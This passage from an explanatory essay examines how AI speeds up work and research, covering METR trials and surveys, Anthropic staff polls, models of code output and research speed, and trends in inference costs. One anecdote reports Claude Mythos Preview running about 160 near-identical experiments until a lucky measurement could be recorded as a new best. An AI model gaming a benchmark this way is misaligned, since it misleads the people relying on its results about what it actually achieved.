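METR believes that the missing people and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias, but the missing people include the heaviest users of AI, who may matter most for AI research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but its evidence about the size of the gain is very weak. The refusals don't measure the gain either, because they show what developers expect from AI, and the developers in the first trial also expected to save time. Someone might also refuse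 to work without AI because it makes the work more pleasant.

METR is considering other designs, all with drawbacks. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop people from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their real work. It could run shorter trials at higher pay. It could also have each person work always or never with AI, which would make it pointless to hold back particular tasks. With that last design, however, more people would refuse to join, and METR would need a larger trial to detect the same effect.

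### Speed uplift and value uplift

Even a perfectly timed trial would not fully measure how much AI helps, because people who get a faster tool start doing different things with it. Speed uplift is how many times longer a person's present tasks would take without AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable the person's output is with AI than without it. People often confuse the two, but they can differ greatly.

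Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI is no help with the usual work. It can, however, build an interactive dashboard for the researcher's data in two hours, a job that would take 40 hours by hand. The dashboard is pleasant to have and is worth about as much as three hours of usual work. The researcher now spends the week like this:

| Task | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Value, in hours of usual work |
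|---|---|---|---|
| Usual work | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Dashboard | 2 | 40 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 78 | 41 |

AI does the dashboard task twenty times faster, so the researcher's current tasks take 40 hours instead of 78, a speed uplift of 1.95. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and done 40 hours of usual work. The value uplift is therefore 41 divided by 40, or 1.025.

The researcher's choices set limits on the dashboard's value even if nobody can measure it. The dashboard must be worth at least two hours of usual work, or it wouldn't be worth building now. It must be worth less than 40 hours, or the researcher would have built it by hand already. The value uplift must therefore be between 1 and the speed uplift of 1.95.

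METR (2026) gives a general version of this argument, borrowed from the way economists measure the cost of living. It adds a third measure, the uplift on old tasks, which is how many times faster AI makes the work that people did before they had it. This is usually too low, since it ignores any benefit from switching to tasks that AI has made cheap. Under some simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift

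In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents, which take an hour each with or without AI, and makes changes to a program, which take five hours each by hand and one hour with AI. The value of a day's output is √(documents × changes), so the engineer needs some of both. In an eight-hour day, the best plan is four documents and 0.8 of a change without AI, and four of each with AI. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.67. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours by hand, so the speed uplift is 3. The value of the day's output rises from about 1.79 to 4, an uplift of 2.24, and all three figures are correct.

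The inequality assumes that people know how fast AI makes them on each task and divide their time sensibly. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt that. Someone who keeps using AI for jobs it slows down could have a speed uplift lower than the uplift on old tasks.

METR staff call a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that such tasks can make the speed uplift overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. One of them started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But the author had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much compared with the effort. Cunningham and Whitfill think this may partly explain why workers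 report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

Records of AI use can have the same problem. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for around 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time those tasks take by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. A standard formula then gives 0.11 × ln(5), or about 0.18. METR objects that the 80% comes from the requests people sent to Claude. A single "task" in an occupation, such as preparing reports and memos, covers many different pieces of work. People will bring Claude the ones it does best, so a fivefold speed-up on those requests doesn't mean the whole category goes five times faster.

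### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them about speed and value separately.

The median speed uplift was 3. For value, METR asked in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. Two of the questions should have given nearly the same answer, because someone who would have needed two months without AI to produce last month's value would have produced about half of it in one month. The answers differed noticeably, so a change of wording can change the result even when the meaning barely changes.

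METR had expected a larger gap between speed and value. If a person spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would take 30 times as long by hand, their speed uplift for the week is 3.9, even if AI doesn't help with anything else.

In METR's survey, the median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. March 2025 falls in the period of METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so their results don't contradict each other, but the survey doesn't show that its respondents were better judges than the developers in the trial.

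The respondents gave both figures, 1.3 for last year and 2 for today, in one sitting, so the two answers aren't separate measurements. Someone who believes that the tools have improved a lot may start from today's figure and work backwards to a lower one for last year. A constant exaggeration would cancel out when the two figures are compared, but this kind of reasoning could make the change itself look too large.

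The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. People with unusual views about AI may have been the most willing to answer. METR removed only ten people for inconsistent or impossible answers, which suggests that most respondents took the questions seriously, but not that they were right. The developers in the first trial also gave consistent but mistaken estimates of their speedup, 24% beforehand and 20% afterwards.

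METR examined the seven people who claimed a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions. Two had public work it could see, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't fit what AI agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two. METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven, but their extreme answers are weak evidence about the other 342 respondents.

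METR's staff reported lower value uplifts than any other group in the survey. They know about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for people's tendency to overestimate. METR leans weakly towards this explanation. Other possible explanations are that they corrected too much or that AI helps less with the work they do.

One survey question asked what people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence of a large gain because it had to use an AI model's guesses at people's salaries, the answers varied widely, and some people would supposedly pay more than they earn. Employees also have no strong reason to pay for something that mostly benefits their employer.

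### Polls and surveys at Anthropic

The largest claims come from inside Anthropic. In a survey for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 16 staff members estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times. If only one person answered 700%, the average without that answer would be about 2.2 times. In March, a Slack poll of 130 people about the stronger Claude Mythos Preview produced an estimate of about 4 times. By October, staff were voting with emoji reactions on Slack, and Brinsa reports an average of about 12 times for the company's most capable internal model.

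These figures don't form a reliable trend, because the method and the respondents changed along with the model. Emoji votes are also a poor way to collect independent opinions, since people can see how their colleagues voted. METR's assessment of Anthropic treated the October polls as very loose evidence, and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

The people who answered 12 may not have been exaggerating. Suppose someone spends 36 hours a week on work that AI doesn't help with, and the other four hours on tasks that AI does 111 times faster. Without AI, those tasks would take 444 hours and the whole week's work would take 480, which is 12 times as long. But the value uplift could still be close to 1 if nobody would have spent 444 hours on those tasks. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys do think about their present tasks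 in this way. For AI to make the work they did before AI 12 times faster, it would have to help with at least eleven twelfths of that work.

Sacher and colleagues, economists at Anthropic, asked about tasks that AI is well suited for. They found that 59% of Anthropic's staff say such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. The speedup across all of someone's work can be smaller. If such tasks used to fill half of someone's week and now go four times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, the same week's work takes 62.5% of the time, an overall uplift of 1.6.

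In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, asked Anthropic to be clearer about the March figure. It wanted the company and its leaders to give their own estimates of the speed-up, with precise definitions and reasons. It also suggested that a third party survey or interview staff and managers, and said Anthropic could leave such surveys out of its reports if it doesn't think they reveal much.

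Anthropic has also used its staff's answers to argue that a model was safe. Its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of the same size, 16 people, to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, describes problems with the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.

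Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact the 11 who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but following up only on the higher answers can only shift the result downward.

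The heading above the main question may have influenced answers in the same direction, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research.

Staff surveys can be biased in either direction. People who like a tool may overstate how much it helps them, but they may also understate what it can do if the question leads them toward a reassuring answer.

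### Asking better questions

METR still thinks surveys are worth running. They are cheap, they cover many kinds of work, and a company can run them without revealing its research. They can also capture what benchmarks and trials miss, such as which tasks people have stopped doing by hand or which experiments they now bother to try. People can answer such questions from memory, but they struggle when they have to imagine last month without AI and estimate the difference.

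METR mainly advises asking about value instead of speed, and defining value carefully. It also suggests asking managers, or people who study productivity, about the employees at their company. They may have a better basis for comparison, because their job includes deciding how much to spend on AI tools. This is plausible but untested. In the first trial, the outside experts overestimated AI's benefits by more than the developers did, so people further from the work aren't necessarily more accurate. But a manager who sees the finished output might do better than an expert who reads a description of a trial.

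For surveys about what a model can do, METR recommends using neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an answer option for chances below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage. Companies should also report how long respondents had used the model and in what form.

METR would like to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report that year. People may be wrong about their uplift in both years, but the comparison would at least show whether they expect too much from the next models, judged by their own later reports. Another idea is to take AI away from some respondents for a month, with a known probability, which would give respondents a reason to think hard about what it is worth to them.

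Companies can also look at records of finished work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that as AI agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees also produced more as they took up new tools. Tracking the same person over time is better than comparing different people, since enthusiastic users of AI might have been more productive anyway. But people may take up a tool just when they start the kind of work that suits it, and the first trial showed how easily a count of code can mislead. Sales and contract counts are harder to inflate by being wordy, but they don't measure research output.

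Checking the extra output also takes time. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Kwa (2026) calculates from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total effective output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good as those written before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

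## From faster work to faster research

Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, but coding is only part of a researcher's job, so a researcher's total output grows by less. Research also needs computing power, which an AI assistant doesn't supply, so the laboratory's research speeds up by even less.

### What the eightfold figure counts

Anthropic counted how many lines of code each contributor merged into the company's shared codebase per day. The number was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting snippets for an engineer to copy, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its 2021 to 2024 level. (Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the rise since 2024 more than eightfold.) In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

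The figure is total output divided by the number of contributors, so a few people who run many agents at once could account for much of the increase. It also includes non-research code, and Kwa points out that research would have sped up less if most of the gain went to people in other jobs. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Coding as half of the job

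Suppose a researcher spends half the time coding and the other half planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If research always needed the same mix of the two, even instant coding could at most double the researcher's output, because the other work would take just as long. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as the company now produces it.

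But researchers can change their mix of tasks. When code is quick to write, they can try ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa, a researcher at METR, modelled this in July 2026 with a production function, a formula economists use to relate inputs to output.

The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function. It raises the amount of each input to a power, which reflects that input's original share of the work, and multiplies the results. Doubling one input therefore always raises output by the same percentage, however much of it there already is. With coding and other work at half the time each, the function is:

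research = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Each doubling of the code multiplies the research by √2, or about 1.41. Anthropic's code has doubled three times, which multiplies the research by (√2)³, or about 2.83. This is Kwa's basic estimate of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total effective output with compute held fixed.

In this model, researchers still spend half their time coding, but they produce eight times as much code per hour. One day of their current work would take 4.5 days without AI, so the speed uplift is 4.5. The value of their research has risen by a factor of only 2.83.

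Kwa chose a coding share of one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. The result depends heavily on this choice:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher uplift from eight times the code |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 |
| 40% | 2.30 |
| 50% | 2.83 |
| 60% | 3.48 |
| 70% | 4.29 |

If researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding, the uplift is below 2.

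These estimates assume that AI doesn't help with the other work. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Anthropic has some evidence that AI does help. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, and had Claude models propose the next step. A separate Claude acted as judge and could see how the session ended. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models may therefore be useful for catching mistakes, but the test gives little reason to think they could take over a good researcher's decisions.

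### Complements and substitutes

Cobb-Douglas assumes one particular degree to which code can replace other work. If the two are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, extra code is of little use without more of the other work. If they are substitutes, like two brands of petrol, more of one makes up for less of the other. The more general CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") function covers the whole range with a number σ, which is below 1 for complements, above 1 for substitutes, and exactly 1 for Cobb-Douglas.

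Let g be how many times more code a researcher writes per hour of coding, β the share of time spent coding before AI, M the rise in code output and U the researcher uplift. If researchers divide their time in the best way, then:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic's figure fixes M at eight, so for each σ there is only one possible pair of g and U. Kwa worked them out with β at one half:

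| σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times as much | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because two effects nearly cancel in each case. If they are complements, extra code is worth less, but researchers would also move time away from coding. For them to still produce eight times the code, AI must have made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are substitutes, extra code is worth more, but some of it comes from spending more hours on coding, so the speed-up per hour must be smaller.

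Kwa calls this a coincidence, and it is one. The cancellation is almost exact when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, but fails for much larger increases. The same formulas give:

| Rise in code output | Uplift with complements (σ = 0.5) | Uplift with Cobb-Douglas | Uplift with substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| 8-fold | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
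| 64-fold | 3.8 | 8.0 | 17.0 |

If Anthropic's output per person ever reaches 64 times the old level, the code count alone will be nearly useless for estimating uplift.

Anthropic reported total output rather than speed, which also affects the estimated uplift. If the company had reported that an hour of coding now yields eight times as much, the uplift would be about 2.2 with a σ of 0.5 and 4.5 with a σ of 2. Total output is more informative because it also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

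Kwa uses the same reasoning to rule out that coding and other work are strong complements. If they were perfect complements, code output could at most double, because the other work would hold it back. Kwa also finds it implausible that Anthropic's contributors code more than 23 times as fast per hour or spend less than 17% of their time coding, so σ should be at least 0.5. The argument assumes that people divide their time well. Someone who is sure that code can't replace much of the other work could just as reasonably conclude that Anthropic's staff write more code than their research needs.

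### What the extra code is worth

The calculation so far treats every line of code the same, but AI probably speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code, where a mistake would have serious consequences. Kwa therefore built a second version in which the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on routine code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, eight times as many lines would mean a speed-up of 22.6 on routine code and 2.8 on high-stakes code. Researcher uplift would then be 2.49, compared with 2.33 if they used to spend 90% of their coding time on routine code and 2.66 if they used to spend 30%.

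AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's first trial had completed tasks both with and without AI, and their AI-assisted changes were about 1.83 times as long, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code. In the second version of the model, this correction alone lowers the estimated uplift to about 2 (between 1.84 and 2.08). In the simpler Cobb-Douglas model, correcting by 1.22 and 2.57 instead gives uplifts of 2.56 and 1.76, respectively.

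The trial used models from early 2025, and Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's count by more than about a factor of two. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then eight times the old level, although the newer models didn't seem much wordier. Even if the whole rise to 2.5 were padding, output would still have grown 3.2-fold since then, which gives an uplift of 1.79. But researchers who produce this much code may stop reading it, and then they wouldn't trim the padding.

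Much of the new code could also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a full rerun of a project's statistical analysis for a single sanity check. As with the earlier dashboard example, people choose to spend time on this code, so it must be worth at least that time. If AI makes a job 25 times faster, the result must be worth at least a 25th of what people would have produced in the time the job takes by hand. The CES formulas already allow for some loss of value as people write more code, so a further discount is justified only if researchers produce more of this low-value code than the formulas predict.

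The third objection is that people may write code because it has become fun, whereas all of Kwa's models assume that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed, so they would have been poor judges of when to use it. Kwa thinks their mistake came partly from inexperience, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

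Kwa's best guess after these objections is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush. He thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush calculates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, researchers have only about 2.5 times as much real code. With half of research time spent on coding, that would be an uplift of 1.58.

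The disagreement is therefore mostly about the code, not the economics, and Anthropic could settle much of it. For example, it could take samples of old and new code, strip out every unnecessary line and compare what remains. It could also record how much time researchers spend coding, which would narrow the range for σ.

### Labour and compute

To get from researchers to the laboratory, we need a second production function. New ideas have to be tested, often in large and expensive experiments, and faster researchers don't make the chips any faster. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research starts from a simple case: if everyone worked X times as fast and the company also had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go X times as fast. Greenblatt's guess for other cases is another Cobb-Douglas function:

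speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes research about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the speed would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

These figures cover only the search for better methods. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and a third to larger training runs, which don't grow faster when researchers work faster. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3), and doubling it would take an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa used the figure of 3.5 for Anthropic's safety threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. If the threshold refers to all AI progress, as it seems to, 5.3 is the better comparison.

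Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible too. They lead to very different conclusions:

| Exponent on labour | Speed of research at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double research speed | Speed of overall progress at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10.1 | 1.24 | 21.2 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 1.51 | 5.3 |
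| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 | 1.71 | 3.7 |

With an exponent of 0.7, Anthropic's methods would already be improving more than twice as fast. With 0.3, the company would be nowhere near.

The two conversions combine into 8^(coding share × exponent on labour), so a given percentage error in either number has the same effect on the result. With the exponent at 0.55, changing the coding share from 30% to 70% raises the research speed multiplier from 1.41 to 2.23. Varying the exponent changes the multiplier by about as much. Correcting for wordy code lowers it from 1.77 to 1.50, while changing σ from 0.5 to 2 only raises it from 1.74 to 1.80. A company can measure how its staff spend their time, but the exponent is much harder to estimate because no laboratory has ever tried multiplying its labour while holding its compute constant.

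The closest attempt is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. But compute could hold research back if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models. Their second model allows for this and produced a very different estimate.

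This matters more than the same question did for code, because there is no observed output to settle the answer. If labour and compute are complements with a σ of 0.5, and labour has a share of 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of 1.55 instead of 1.77. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 11, and even infinitely fast researchers could only make research 2.2 times as fast.

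### The claimed fourfold gain

In April 2026, Anthropic made its own conversion from productivity to research progress in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Technical staff reported that they were about four times as productive. Anthropic took this seriously but estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, partly because promising ideas still need large amounts of compute to test. It added that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed.

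Greenblatt doubted both figures. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Having four times as many employees would help much less, because people can't always work on the steps of a project at the same time. Greenblatt considered a fourfold gain very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The 1.55 is close to the 1.58 that follows from Rush's discounts. Greenblatt also believed that the Anthropic employees who had thought most carefully about the question would give a figure nearer 1.5 than 4.

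In Greenblatt's model, a true fourfold gain would make research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. It would also shorten Greenblatt's median forecasts, from four years to 1.3 for AI that can automate coding and from five years to 2.5 for AI that matches people at AI research. The forecasts would shorten mostly because a gain that large would mean today's models are already much closer to those abilities than Greenblatt had thought, and less because of the faster progress itself.

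Greenblatt found the figure of 40 even harder to believe. Progress doubles at an uplift of about 5 in Greenblatt's model and about 8 in the model of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. If an uplift of 40 only doubles progress, the exponent on labour in a simple Cobb-Douglas model is about 0.19, about a third of Greenblatt's. A real fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of just 1.3. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, so outsiders can't tell whether it believes labour matters so little. It might have meant that staff would have to report a 40-fold gain before it believed progress had doubled, because people answer such surveys loosely. Greenblatt asked the company to explain its model or let a third party review it, which seems reasonable, since the conversion determines how alarming a given uplift is.

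Anthropic has more direct evidence that work can speed up much more than research does. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

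More experiments don't always mean more knowledge either. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After finishing the real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, until it got a lucky measurement it could record as a new best. Counting experiments would have overstated how productive the session was.

### Whether a speed-up lasts

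Greenblatt's formula gives the speed of research at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns. As researchers use up the easy ideas, the same effort may bring smaller improvements, and the speed-up would fade.

Two METR researchers and seven other economists modelled this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) to learn whether to expect AI's abilities to grow faster than they have so far (METR, 2026). Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, defined as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Let ε be the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when A rises by 1% and research labour stays the same. If ε is constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(ε−1).

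If ε is above 1, growth gets faster as methods improve, and the acceleration sustains itself. If ε is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. A one-time speed-up of 1.77 would then wear off by the time A had roughly tripled, unless labour or compute kept growing. Past estimates suggest that ε is not above 1. But better methods also produce AI systems that are better at research, which adds to the labour. This extra feedback could make the acceleration self-sustaining even if ε is 1 or less.

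Compute also keeps growing, and Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year. At an exponent of 0.45, this raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year without help from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research input would be about five times as high, but AI assistance would account for only a doubling. Research itself would speed up by less than five times, because part of the increase would offset diminishing returns.

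## Measuring the cost of a fixed result

Researchers can avoid needing a scale of ability by picking a result that some model has already achieved, such as 75% on a certain test, and recording how many dollars, units of compute or hours it takes to achieve it again. All three measures have a true zero and equal steps.

### The price of a test score

Roodman and Bye reported for Epoch AI in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, at different dates over three years. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% (0.53⁴), or roughly a thirteenth, after a year. Coarser evidence suggests that prices have fallen this fast since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

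The main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, compared with 47-fold for 18 months at the average rate.

Much of the difference comes from how recently a model first reached the score. Soon after that, the price of reaching the score drops by about 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it drops by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slowed evenly in between, a typical price would fall a little over 100-fold in its first 18 months. The rest of the gap arises because this case compares one early reasoning model with one very cheap later model. Rates also differ by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold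 for mathematics.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors offer it too. Part of the early fall in price would then come from shrinking profit margins rather than from a lower cost of producing an answer. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, worried that because AI companies lose money, prices may have fallen further than costs. But subsidies would have to be very large to explain most of the trend. A price that falls thirteenfold a year for three years falls about 2,200-fold in total. If companies charged the full cost at the start and half of it at the end, costs would still have fallen 10.3-fold a year. If costs had fallen only fivefold a year, customers would have to be paying about an eighteenth of the cost by the end.

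Cheaper computing power doesn't explain most of the decline either. Computing prices fell roughly 1.5-fold a year, about a sixth as fast on a logarithmic scale. The remaining eight- or ninefold yearly decline must come from other things, such as smaller models that match older, larger ones.

The price of finished work probably falls much more slowly than the price of an answer, as another reader pointed out, because someone has to run the retries and check the output. Suppose that an answer costs 30 cents and a person spends $2 worth of time checking it. A 725-fold fall in the cost of the answer would lower the total from $2.30 to just over $2.00, a saving of 13%.

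Other estimates of the price fall vary widely. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, an earlier analysis of six benchmarks, found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

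One reason for the spread is that Epoch's earlier analysis used the price per token (a word or piece of a word). If the price per token falls tenfold but a new reasoning model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. Roodman and Bye avoid this problem by measuring the cost per question.

### Less compute for the same ability

Prices reflect the combined effects of better methods, cheaper chips and lower profit margins. To isolate the effect of better methods, researchers can measure how much less training compute a later model needs to match an earlier model's performance. They call this reduction algorithmic progress.

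*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It used published results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

A single rate like this is only meaningful if a better method saves the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested algorithms from the same period and found that it often doesn't. Gundlach writes in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that new algorithms had larger effects as models used more compute. The biggest gains came from innovations whose effects grew with compute, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

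Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as the standard design in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows evenly between those points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.3. A company would then appear to make algorithmic progress just by training bigger models. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which would keep the distortion small because compute doesn't grow much in that time.

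Experiments on small models do find fairly slow progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. The paper compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests rather than by their error in predicting a fixed text, because that error depends partly on how much a model's training data resembles the text.

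At the other extreme, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* finds that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls by a median of 16-fold a year and a mean of about 60-fold. The mean is higher because the compute needed fell extremely fast for a few levels. The analysis leaves out commercial models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well. For example, OpenAI's o1 may have reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and with less compute. If so, the starting point for that level is too high, and the fall since then looks too steep.

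Large gains in efficiency still happen. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, with about 50 times less compute. The run cost around half a million dollars. The 50-fold figure compares two companies' recipes rather than one company's recipe at two dates, so it isn't a yearly rate.

### A public race to train a small model

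The NanoGPT speedrun is an unusually well-documented case of progress towards a fixed result. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its error in predicting web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. The starting point is the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Every record comes with its code and a description of what changed. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. That is a 31-fold speedup, or roughly 6.5-fold a year.

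But 6.5-fold a year is a poor estimate of how fast the field invents better methods, because many contestants used ideas that others had already published, in effect applying several years of research in a few months. By one count, ideas taken straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new idea. Since the original GPT-2 in 2019, training efficiency has grown by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

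The later records contain more original work. A third of those set since January 2025 came from new ideas, so the contest has gradually become a better measure of invention. But not every gain requires deep thought. One contestant made training 30% faster mostly by switching to a newly released library.

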